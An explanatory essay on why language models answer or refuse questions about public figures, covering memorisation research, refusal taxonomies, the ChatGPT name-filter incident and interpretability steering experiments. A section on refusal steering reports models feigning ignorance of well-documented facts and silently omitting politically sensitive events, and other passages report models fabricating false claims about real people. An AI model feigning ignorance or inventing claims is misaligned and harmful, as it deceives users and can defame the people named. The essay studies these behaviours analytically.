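# Memorised facts and safety training: what decides how a language model answers questions about public figures

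## What a model learns about famous people, and what is trained into it later

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in two stages. In pre-training, the network processes a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. It learns facts as a by-product, because storing "Florence" in its weights helps it continue the phrase "Dante was born in". Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Part of post-training is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse or only partly answer certain requests, including some for personal information. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model, and the post-trained model that users interact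 with is called a chat model.

During pre-training, a model memorises details about public figures (people who are widely written about because of a public role), such as their dates of birth, marriages and illnesses. Safety training later teaches it some caution about these same details, but chat models often still answer questions about them. A common hypothesis is that memorised knowledge "overrides" safety training. However, models sometimes refuse to give even famous facts, and sometimes the developer's rules permit the answer, so there is nothing to override.

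### How facts about people get into the weights

The process is easiest to observe with invented people. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on made-up biographies, each giving one person's date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and home. Learning went through three phases. The networks first learned the general pattern of these details, such as which dates are common, without linking any of them to a person. Their performance then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. After this plateau, they began to connect each name with that person's details.

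During the standstill, the network was developing the mechanism it uses to recall facts. Its early layers combine the parts of a name into a single internal representation. Middle layers use that representation as a key to look up what the weights store about the person, and a late layer selects the detail needed to answer the question. The network therefore retrieves everything else about a person through the name. These networks were tiny, with 44 million parameters outside their vocabulary tables, but earlier work that Zucchet and colleagues cite found much the same arrangement in large models.

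A language model learns a fact better the more often its training text repeats it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. As that count rose from ten to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% to above 55%. Human annotators who had the source text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about obscure things are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model from scratch after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell steeply on questions that had previously had many documents, so the link is very probably causal.

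Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found a similar result using a cruder measure of popularity, the monthly Wikipedia page views of the person or thing each question was about. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, out of 14,000, the models they compared scored between 15% and 19%. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects.

A subject's fame is only a rough guide to whether a model knows a particular fact about it. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the subject of a question and its answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer tracked the number of documents mentioning the subject alone. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar pattern for entities such as universities, museums and bridges. For prominent ones, models gave the right name in 73% of cases and the right founding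 or opening year in 47%; for obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Each fact seems to need its own mentions in the training data. Fame therefore does not guarantee that a model knows a person's date of birth, although the gap between names and dates may well be smaller for people, since a biography usually gives the date of birth in its first line.

The 2022 studies need a large correction for current models, which often store facts they fail to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately. They counted a fact as stored if a model could complete it when given the original Wikipedia passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer plain questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions. The strongest of the 13 models stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but without intermediate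 reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those it had stored. For rarely visited pages, the figures were 94.5% and 63.3%. So a frontier model that cannot give a minor figure's details may still have them stored, even without any effect from safety training. All of these facts come from Wikipedia, so the result does not extend to people without a page.

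For such people the mathematics is less kind. A date of birth is an arbitrary fact: nothing else about a person allows one to work it out. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model whose probabilities match its training text will fabricate facts of this sort, meaning that it states false ones with confidence, at roughly the rate at which they occur just once in the data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to questions and to the answer "I don't know". For birthdays their bound is

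error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

and it holds with at least 99% probability. Here N is the number of training examples and s the share of them whose question turns up exactly once. The 364 counts the wrong dates that compete with each right one, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the data. With a lot of data and a well-calibrated model, s is nearly all that remains. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, perhaps in an obituary, one should expect a base model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Einstein's appears again and again, and large models seldom miss it.

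### Reciting a text and recalling a fact

Privacy research has mostly used "memorisation" in the narrower of its two senses, in which a model reproduces a passage of its training text word for word. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy and machine learning and classified 92% of them as being about either memorisation of training data or cryptographic protection of users' chats. They argue that this focus leaves more pressing harms with very little attention.

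Answering a question about a public figure seldom requires reciting a text word for word. In an example from Zucchet and colleagues, a model that can reproduce the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorised it, while one that can use the information in any wording has knowledge. From here on, "memorised fact" refers to what they call knowledge. It means a fact that the model can produce from its weights, without search or documents, whether or not it repeats a source's wording.

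After later training, a model may stop reciting its sources word for word but still use their content. Mireshghallah's talk *Emergent Misalignment Through the Lens of Non-verbatim Memorization* presented tests in which models continued passages from novels or wrote stories from a borrowed opening event. Post-training reduced the literal copying but did not always reduce the reuse of plots and characters.

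### What post-training adds

Post-training usually starts with demonstrations. People or other models write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the base model to produce similar answers. Next comes preference training, in which raters compare two answers to the same request and the developer adjusts the model to make the kind they prefer more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some variants use an AI system's judgements instead, and others do without a separate model to score answers.

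Safety training uses the same methods on different material. The demonstrations include requests that the model should decline, and the comparisons rank a polite refusal above a harmful answer. Depending on the example, the model learns to refuse because it does not know the answer or because it should not give it. Users can easily mistake one kind of refusal for the other.

Post-training can also encourage guessing, if the developer tunes the model for popular benchmarks. Most of these give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that declining is then never the best choice, since even a blind guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365, scores better on average. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − (1 −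 p)·t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so a blind guess at a birthday lowers the expected score. Whether a chat model gives a date therefore depends partly on how its developer scored its answers, independently of any privacy rule.

### Three meanings of "dominates"

To say that memory dominates safety training, or the reverse, can mean at least three things.

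The first concerns what users see. Memory dominates the outcome if chat models mostly answer a certain kind of question, and safety training dominates it if they mostly decline.

The second concerns control, meaning which factor changes the outcome when it alone changes. Kandpal and colleagues changed only memory when they deleted documents and retrained. To change only safety training, one could post-train the same base model twice, once with examples of declining and once without. A correct answer needs the fact in the weights, so deleting the fact always prevents the answer and always makes memory look decisive. A fairer test keeps the safety training fixed and strengthens the memory, to see whether a refusal turns into an answer.

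The third question is whether the fact is still in the weights after training. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions on matters such as spouses and authors to three small open models. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, to tell right answers from wrong ones. By this measure, the models held on average 40% more knowledge than their output probabilities indicated. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The study did not involve safety training, but it shows that a model can store a fact and still fail to state it.

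Outcome, control and storage can differ, as an invented case shows. Suppose that thousands of documents mention the novelist Ilse Varn's marriage to a pianist, and that a developer has trained a chat model to decline all questions about marriages. A user asks whom Varn married, and the model declines, so safety training dominates in outcome. It also dominates in control, because the same base model names the pianist when it is post-trained without the examples of declining. But the memory survives in storage, because a probe on the refusing model still picks the pianist from a list of otherwise wrong names. If the developer then changes the rule to allow questions about the marriages of public figures, the model names the pianist, and memory dominates in outcome. Control still lies with safety training, because the rule has changed and the memory has not.

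Such a clean comparison is seldom possible with real models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% on Li's factual questions, and the later Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. Li attributes the drop mostly to Opus 4.8 answering "I don't know" more readily, which would mean that the model's responses changed but its stored facts did not. That is plausible, but Li's analysis of shared mistakes suggests that Opus 4.6 and the intermediate Opus 4.7 came from separate training runs, so their stored facts may differ too.

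### One question, four names

There are three competing accounts of why models so often answer questions about famous people. In the override account, safety training makes the model reluctant to give anyone's personal details, but a strong enough memory overcomes that reluctance. In the recognition account, the model says "I don't know" by default, and a name that appeared often in the training data switches that default off, whether or not the model has memorised the particular fact. In the permission account, the model has learned a rule that allows ordinary facts about public figures and protects private people.

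Put one harmless question, "When was this person born?", to a chat model without search, for four different names.

| Name | Override | Recognition | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head of state | The right date | The right date | The right date |
| A minor athlete | A refusal on privacy grounds, because the memory is weak | A date, quite possibly a wrong one | The right date if the model can recall it, otherwise a guess or "I don't know" |
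| A private person | A refusal on privacy grounds | "I don't know" | A refusal on privacy grounds, even if the date is in the weights |
| An invented name | A refusal on privacy grounds | "I don't know" | Probably the same refusal, since nothing marks the name as public |

The head of state example does not distinguish between the accounts, although it is the one people usually have in mind when they speak of memory overriding safety. The athlete example distinguishes between them best, but even there a single answer proves little. A correct date is consistent with both recognition and permission, and the findings of Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may have the date in its weights and still fail to produce it. To separate override from permission with a famous name, one has to ask about something that the rule protects even for famous people, such as a home address. The override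 account then predicts an answer wherever the memory is strong, while the permission account predicts a refusal.

The invented name is a control, because the model's weights cannot contain any facts about it. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, scored names by how many of 36 models recognised them, and their invented people scored near zero. That score treats "unknown" and a made-up biography alike, so it cannot show which the models produced. Some models may have made up biographies. In work by Zucchet and colleagues, small networks began to make confident predictions about people absent from their training data as soon as they had learned anything about individuals.

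Kalai and colleagues report a real case similar to the athlete's. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai himself, a published researcher but not a celebrity, and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Either recognition of the name or training that rewards guessing would explain this. The override account fits badly, at least for that model, because a weak memory should have left a privacy refusal in place, and the model didn't refuse.

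## Not knowing, not being allowed to say, and being blocked

A chat model may fail to give a fact about a person because it cannot recall the fact, because it was trained to withhold it, or because separate software blocked the answer. Attributing every missing answer to caution would therefore overstate the effect of safety training.

In a knowledge refusal, the model declines because it lacks the fact, or says that it does. If asked what colour Alexander the Great's eyes were, it might reply that historical records do not document this. In a policy refusal, the model declines because it was trained not to answer. If asked for the personal mobile number of the mayor of Toronto, it might reply that it can't help with finding private contact details. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) uses both examples to define its categories of refusal.

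A model can use the same words, such as "I can't provide that", for a knowledge refusal and a policy refusal. A knowledge refusal ends if the model learns the fact, and a policy refusal ends if the developer changes the training. Some refusals have both causes and would continue if only one were removed. For example, a privacy rule may stop a model from giving out the mayor's mobile number, but the model has probably never seen the number either. Without the rule, it would either admit that it doesn't know the number or make one up.

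An external filter is software, separate from the model's weights, that blocks a question or an answer. For example, a user asks who a certain professor is, and the app shows an error message. This looks like a policy refusal, and in both cases the developer has chosen to stop the answer. But the model generates a policy refusal itself, whereas a filter overrides the model's output. A fixed message suggests a filter but doesn't prove there is one, because a model can also be trained to produce a stock phrase. Researchers at Ghent University counted error messages, canned refusals and generated refusals separately in a study of political figures.

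An omission is an answer that leaves out a well-known fact without saying so. For example, a model asked for the biography of a minister who resigned after a bribery conviction might describe her schooling and her reforms but not the conviction. An omission can pass for an ordinary summary, since every short biography leaves things out. The two differ in how prominent the missing fact is in other accounts of her life, and in whether the user asked about it. Even when an omission is glaring, its cause is unclear, because the model may have failed to recall the conviction.

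A fabrication is a confident answer that is false. Brian Hood, a mayor in Australia, took legal action against OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been arrested for bribery, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024). A reader can't tell a fabrication from a correctly recalled fact by its wording, and has to check it against another source. Without that check, the reader could mistake a fabricated detail about someone's private life for a memorised fact that safety training failed to stop the model from revealing.

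### Sorting refusals by their reasons

Von Recum and colleagues classified refusals by reason because earlier schemes dealt mostly with what a model should not do. Their 16 categories fall into two main branches. The "should not" branch covers privacy, the law, copyright, dangerous information, explicit content and instructions from the developer. The "cannot" branch covers requests beyond the model's skills or its input and output formats, questions with a false premise, questions about the model's own preferences, and missing information.

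Missing information has four subtypes, which have different implications for a question about a person. The event may have happened after the developer collected the training data. The fact may exist somewhere but not in that data. The user may have left out necessary context, as in a question about a friend's favourite film. Or the answer may be something nobody knows, such as the size of John F. Kennedy's left index toe. If a model declines to answer that last kind of question, we learn nothing about how well it remembers Kennedy.

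The privacy category depends on the kind of fact as well as on the person. In the Toronto example, the model gives the mayor's office number and refuses only when the user asks for her personal one. The category also covers information that could help someone stalk or harass the person, even if disclosing it would be legal.

To see how well these categories fit real refusals, von Recum and colleagues gathered 8,650 of them from public datasets of the kind used in post-training. More than half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and chat models. GPT-4o proposed labels for each refusal, and one of eight human annotators checked them. About a quarter of the refusals ended up with two labels.

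Four annotators then independently labelled a smaller set of 501 refusals without seeing the earlier labels. All four chose the same category in only 27% of cases, and in 10.2% they used four or more categories between them. Pairs of annotators scored between 0.42 and 0.59 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate agreement, but the sample was deliberately hard, since von Recum and colleagues had picked the refusals for their variety, and typical refusals are probably easier to sort.

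Much of the disagreement arose because many refusals included no reason. The annotators had to infer it from the question, which is risky for questions about people. Someone who reads "Sorry, I can't help with that" after a request for a home address is likely to choose "privacy", even if the model had no address to give. The label then reflects the type of question, and the cause of the refusal remains unknown. The subtypes of missing information are also hard to label, because an annotator would have to search the training data to tell whether a fact was absent from it, and developers seldom publish that data.

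Language models did no better at classifying refusals. Of those that von Recum and colleagues tried, Mistral Large agreed most often with the majority of the annotators, in 52.1% of cases, against 6.25% expected by chance. They could not assess OpenAI's o1 because it frequently refused to classify the refusals. Current models would probably score higher, but no classifier can recover the reason for a refusal from text that doesn't contain it.

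### When a model claims not to know

Von Recum and colleagues left out replies that neither answer nor decline, which they regard as malfunctions rather than refusals. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, count such replies as refusals. They studied how Chinese open models respond to politically sensitive questions and found that searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" did not work for detecting refusals. They therefore had a second language model judge each answer, using written guidelines that describe twelve kinds of refusal. These include flat refusals, extreme vagueness, moral lectures, official praise in place of an answer, and corrupted text.

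The fifth kind is feigned ignorance, in which the model "pretends not to know about well-established facts". In one example, a user asks for the basic principles of evolution, and the model replies that it is "drawing a blank" and that a biology textbook might help. An equivalent reply about a public figure would be "I'm not sure what Nelson Mandela was known for." Such a reply is worded like a knowledge refusal but has the same cause as a policy refusal.

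Under the guidelines, a judge distinguishes pretended ignorance from real ignorance by how well known the fact is. If a model says it is unsure about something highly specialised or recent, the judge may accept this as a real limit of its knowledge, but if the fact is well documented, the judge should count a refusal. This works well enough for evolution, which any large chat model can explain, but is less reliable for the lesser-known details of a famous person's life. Calderon and colleagues found that even frontier models fail to recall some of what they have stored about popular subjects. A judge who assumes that a model knows whatever is well documented would mistake some of these failures for pretence.

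The judge also receives only the final answer, even when the model writes out its reasoning first. That reasoning might show the model recalling the fact and then denying it, which would be much better evidence. Without such evidence, "feigned" is an inference from how famous the fact is. Confirming it requires getting the same model to produce the fact in some other way.

Some of the examples in the guidelines would count as omissions under the definitions used here. The guidelines classify one answer about Tiananmen Square in 1989 as feigned ignorance, but it contains no claim of ignorance. It describes New Year celebrations down to the number of lanterns, without mentioning the protests or the military crackdown. In another example, a user asks for Xi Jinping's most controversial decisions, and the answer praises his policies on poverty and the environment. A search for explicit refusals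 would miss both answers.

A refusal rate can therefore depend heavily on how refusal is defined. Using their broad definition, García-Ferrero and colleagues found that the model Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking refused 92% of 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics. The rate for the same answers would be lower under von Recum and colleagues' definition, which requires the model to decline openly. The judge gave only an overall verdict on each answer, so feigned ignorance cannot be separated from other refusals in the 92%.

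### The name that ChatGPT could not print

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, when users asked who he was, ChatGPT began to answer, then erased its text and displayed the message "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Other affected names included Brian Hood and the television journalist David Faber.

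OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged Mayer's name and kept it out of responses, and that the company had fixed the problem. So the immediate cause was a faulty flag in a separate tool, not something the model had learned.

OpenAI did not explain why the tool had flagged this name, or which David Mayer it concerned. One candidate was a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023. In his last years he had dealt with frozen payments and thwarted travel plans because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used his name as an alias. Reddit users suggested David Mayer de Rothschild instead, but the technology site Ars Technica reported finding no evidence for this.

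The reason for blocking the other names is less certain. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica report, traced the errors to a hard-coded filter, a fixed list of names written into the software. He dated it to April 2023, after OpenAI settled a defamation dispute with Hood, and said its purpose was to stop ChatGPT from making false statements about people. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* dismissed this explanation as speculation. Edwards replied in the article's comments that OpenAI knew of his reporting and had not disputed it.

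His explanation fits some of the names well. Like Hood, Turley had complained of false statements, in his case about accusations of sexual harassment that do not seem to exist. But Zittrain said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him, and Ars Technica got no error when it tried the name of Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. A filter very probably existed, but defamation complaints alone do not explain which names were on the list.

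Whatever the reason for blocking a name, a user who typed it would have seen the same error whether the model's weights held accurate facts about the person, false ones or none. The error also couldn't show whether safety training had made the model cautious about that person, because the filter discarded the model's answer either way. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that the problem affected the consumer ChatGPT apps but not OpenAI's API, the interface programmers use to send questions to its models. Asking the same question through the API would have been the obvious way to find out how a model itself responded to the name.

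In one situation, the error does hint that the model has memorised the answer rather than that it lacks it. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), which Zittrain directs, quotes him as saying that ChatGPT also broke down on questions to which his name was the answer. Since the user had not typed the name, the model had presumably produced it and set off the filter.

ChatGPT's own explanations didn't help either. After the fix, The New York Times asked it why it couldn't give Mayer's name, and it answered that it wasn't sure and could normally mention any name. A model has no access to a list kept in separate software unless someone supplies it, so this answer isn't evidence about the filter. When asked about the confusion with the Chechen rebel, ChatGPT replied that it had no direct information on this in its training data. That reply has the form of a knowledge refusal, so within about two weeks,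 questions about Mayer had triggered both a filter and a claim of ignorance.

### Why a refusal rate cannot settle the question

Suppose that a researcher has ruled out external filters and settled on a definition of refusal. The share of questions that a model refuses, r, still combines three separate quantities:

r = P(known) × P(withheld | known) + P(unknown) × P(declined | unknown)

P(known) is the share of questions whose answers the model can recall, and P(unknown) is the remainder. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(withheld | known) is the share of known facts that the model refuses to give. Safety training is supposed to raise this share and, according to the override hypothesis, a strong memory lowers it. P(declined | unknown) is the share of unknown facts for which the model declines to answer rather than guessing.

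Suppose three models each get the same 100 questions, any memorised fact they give is correct, and all their guesses are wrong.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts known | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Known facts withheld | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Unknown facts declined | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Right answers | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Refusals | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Two models can both refuse 40% of questions about public figures for different reasons. Model A knows every fact and withholds 40% of them. Model B knows half the facts, withholds none of those, and declines 80% of the questions about the rest. The refusal rate alone can't distinguish these models, so it can't show what safety training has done.

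Counting right and wrong answers as well as refusals separates A from B, but not B from C. Both B and C give 50 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 refusals, although C has memorised the answers to all 40 questions it refuses and B has memorised none of them. The three counts always add up to 100, so only two are independent, which is too few to determine three unknowns. They still set limits, because a model has memorised at least the facts it gets right and at most all the facts except those it gets wrong. For B and C, that is between 50 and 90 facts.

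The formula also shows why a refusal rate that falls as people become more famous is weak evidence that memory overrides safety training. Suppose a model refuses 10% of the questions whose answers it has memorised and 80% of the questions it cannot answer, whoever the person is. If it has memorised 20% of the facts about obscure people, it refuses 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 66% of the questions about them. If it has memorised 90% of the facts about celebrities, it refuses 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 17%. The refusal rate falls by almost three quarters, even though the model withholds the same share of memorised facts in both groups. More generally, whenever a model refuses questions about unknown facts more often than questions about memorised ones, memorising more facts is enough on its own to lower its refusal rate.

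If the override account is right, P(withheld | known), the probability that the model withholds a fact it knows, must fall as the memory grows stronger, even among facts covered by the same rule. The comparison has to be limited to such facts because the permission account also predicts a fall for public figures.

The reason a model gives for refusing does not show whether it knows the fact, so sorting refusals by reason cannot fill in the formula either. A model may cite privacy when asked for a fact it never had, such as the mayor's mobile number, and that refusal belongs under P(declined | unknown). It may also feign ignorance, which makes a withheld fact look like an unknown one. Tests that recover the separate terms must therefore establish what a model knows by some means other than asking it directly.

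## How recognising a name makes a model answer

According to the recognition account, a chat model by default says it can't answer a question about a person, and a familiar name switches this default off. The account covers refusals due to a lack of knowledge, not those based on a privacy rule. Researchers have tested it by observing and changing a model's internal activity while it answers, so they don't have to trust the reasons the model gives.

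### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model in separate prompts which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model answered "Basketball" for Jordan, but it did not recognise Batkin's name, so it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

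The model declined to name Batkin's sport when asked in a conversation. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it only the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the conversation format, it behaved like a base model and continued with "Pickleball". It had the same information about Batkin in both cases, so the conversation format must have made it decline.

To find out how, Lindsey and colleagues looked for features, which are components of a model's internal activity that each stand for one concept, such as "sport" or "unfamiliar name". Because single neurons rarely correspond to single concepts, the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million features to imitate much of the model's computation. They traced which features strengthened or weakened which others to produce the first word of the answer. The substitute is an approximation, so they then tested their conclusions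 by changing the same activity in the original model.

In the Batkin question, the mention of sport activates features that push the model towards naming one. The conversation format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, which is why Lindsey and colleagues describe declining as the default. These features are normally active when an assistant says that it lacks information or disputes something the user has assumed. The word fragments that make up "Michael Batkin", together with a general feature for first names, activate features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. The push towards an apology therefore ends up stronger than the push towards a sport.

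In the Jordan question, the name activates features specific to Michael Jordan. Those activate more general features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model then outputs "Basketball" instead of an apology.

If this description is right, changing the features should change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues tested this without adding or removing any facts the model had memorised. When they activated the known-answer and known-entity features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport.

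Contrary to expectation, activating the unfamiliar-name features during the Jordan question did not make the model refuse. Interventions also generally had interesting effects only when they made features much more active than they had been on the original questions. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successful ones. The study therefore shows that recognition can switch off a default refusal in one model from 2024, but not how often this happens.

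### Recognition comes from pre-training

An earlier study of smaller, open models suggests where the two parts of this mechanism come from. It relied on directions in the models' activations. An activation is the list of numbers, often thousands of them, that represents a word fragment at a given layer of the model. It can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across all the numbers. If the activations of unfamiliar names consistently lie further along one direction than those of familiar names, that direction represents unfamiliarity.

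Researchers can use a direction to read a model's state, by measuring how far along it an activation lies. They can also use it to change that state, by adding a multiple of the direction while the model is running:

new activation = x + αd

Here x is the original activation, d the direction and α the strength of the change. Changing the activation in this way is called steering. If steering changes the answer, the direction affects the model's behaviour, whereas a successful reading shows only that the two are correlated.

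In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) began by testing which names the base versions of Google's Gemma 2 models could recall facts about. They took basketball players, films, songs and cities from the database Wikidata and had the models complete facts about each. They counted an entity as known if a model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

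They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few active components out of many possible ones, each with its own direction. For each component, they calculated how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones:

separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

The reverse difference identified components for unknown names. The researchers scored each component on all four types of entity and chose the one with the highest minimum score, to avoid picking one that worked only for, say, films. The best components were in the middle layers. One responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to an unknown player called Wilson Brown and to "Turquoise Submarine", but also to "Michael Joordan", so a misspelling can be enough to make a famous name look unfamiliar.

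Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in a base model, but they also affected refusals in the chat model. The researchers put 100 questions about unknown entities to the two-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. Without steering, it refused some questions of every type. Steering towards "unknown" raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types, while steering towards "known" lowered it slightly. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers edited the weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" direction. In individual examples, steering made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player and invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

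The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The steering was also strong, adding a pattern about twice as large as the activation itself. Even so, the most natural explanation is that a model learns to recognise names in pre-training and that post-training connects this signal to declining.

Evidence from models without post-training supports this explanation. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) studied the Pythia base models, whose training text is public. They replaced real names with similar invented ones and used a search tool to check, on a sample, that the invented names hardly ever occurred in that text. In models with more than two billion parameters, a probe distinguished real names from invented ones in over 90% of pairs. Yet the models strongly preferred a specific completion for both. After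 "was born in", for example, they preferred a particular place to a safe phrase such as "his hometown". Some base models do occasionally decline to answer, but in Pythia the recognition signal had little effect on generation.

Recognition also seems to affect whether the model can retrieve a fact at all. In the later layers of Gemma 2, certain components carry details from the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that these components drew more on familiar names than on unfamiliar ones, and that steering towards "unknown" reduced this transfer even for a name the model knew. When a steered model says it doesn't know, its refusal may therefore not be only a decision not to answer. It may also be partly unable to retrieve the fact, even though its weights still contain it.

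### When the name is familiar but the fact is not

According to the recognition account, a familiar name is enough to switch off a model's default refusal. The model should therefore sometimes make up an answer when it recognises the person but doesn't know the fact in question.

Lindsey and colleagues traced one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team, the model said it could not confidently name one.

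The model's internal activity differed between the two names, as the account predicts. For Batson, the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" features were active, and the known-answer features were not. Artificially activating the known-answer features made the model invent a paper, and stronger activation increased the effect. For Karpathy, several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused. So the familiar name had led the model to answer a question whose answer it could not recall.

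Google's model Gemma showed the same outward pattern in 2025, when it made false claims about the US senator Marsha Blackburn. Google then withdrew it from AI Studio, its online tool for developers. As with DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, either recognition of the name or training that rewards guessing would explain the false claims. The internal cause is not established, so the case illustrates the kind of harm this failure can do but does not confirm the mechanism.

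A model may have some signal that a particular answer is wrong even when it recognises the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, using only questions that it had answered. They found a component that, given one right and one wrong answer, was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. This component was also active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. The signal had not been enough to stop the model from answering these questions. The result covers films, songs and cities but not basketball players, because Gemma 2B refused almost every question about players.

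### Degrees of familiarity

So far, names have been treated as either known or unknown, but real people range from world-famous to obscure. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether a model's internal signal of familiarity varies with how well known a name is. He collected 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, divided each type into ten groups by page views on Polish Wikipedia, and added 240 invented names. He then trained probes to read familiarity from the activations of 12 chat models at the end of a question such as "Who is this person?", before the model began to answer.

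In every model family, the probes could distinguish real names from invented ones, but how well they tracked popularity depended on the training text. For the Bielik and PLLuM families, which had extra training on Polish, the rank correlation between familiarity and page views was between 0.28 and 0.57, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. For the multilingual Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, it was at most 0.11. Size alone made little difference, as Qwen3's correlation stayed near zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

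PLLuM-12B started as Mistral-NeMo-12B, and PLLuM-8B as Llama-3.1-8B. Further pre-training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in the 12B model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the 8B model. A model trained on little Polish text may therefore only weakly recognise the name of someone famous in Poland.

Spelling may explain part of the familiarity score. A simple classifier that used only letter patterns told real names from invented ones in 79% of pairs. The probes on the four largest models did better, at 86–93%, so they were detecting more than spelling. Brzezinka also cautions that his probes only distinguish real names from invented ones, and that a model might register that a person exists without storing anything useful about them.

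He then tested whether familiarity affects refusals in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model, using three groups of 42 athletes. He took the difference between the model's average activations for well-known athletes and for the other two groups, and added or subtracted this difference at one middle layer while the model answered. The table gives the share of questions it refused.

| Athletes | No steering | Steered towards familiar | Steered towards unfamiliar |
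|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure but real | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

Steering changed whether the model answered but gave it no new information. Once it stopped refusing questions about obscure and invented athletes, it made up fluent biographies for them. Steering with random directions of the same size never caused a refusal in Polish and often produced nonsense, so the effect was not simply due to disturbing the model.

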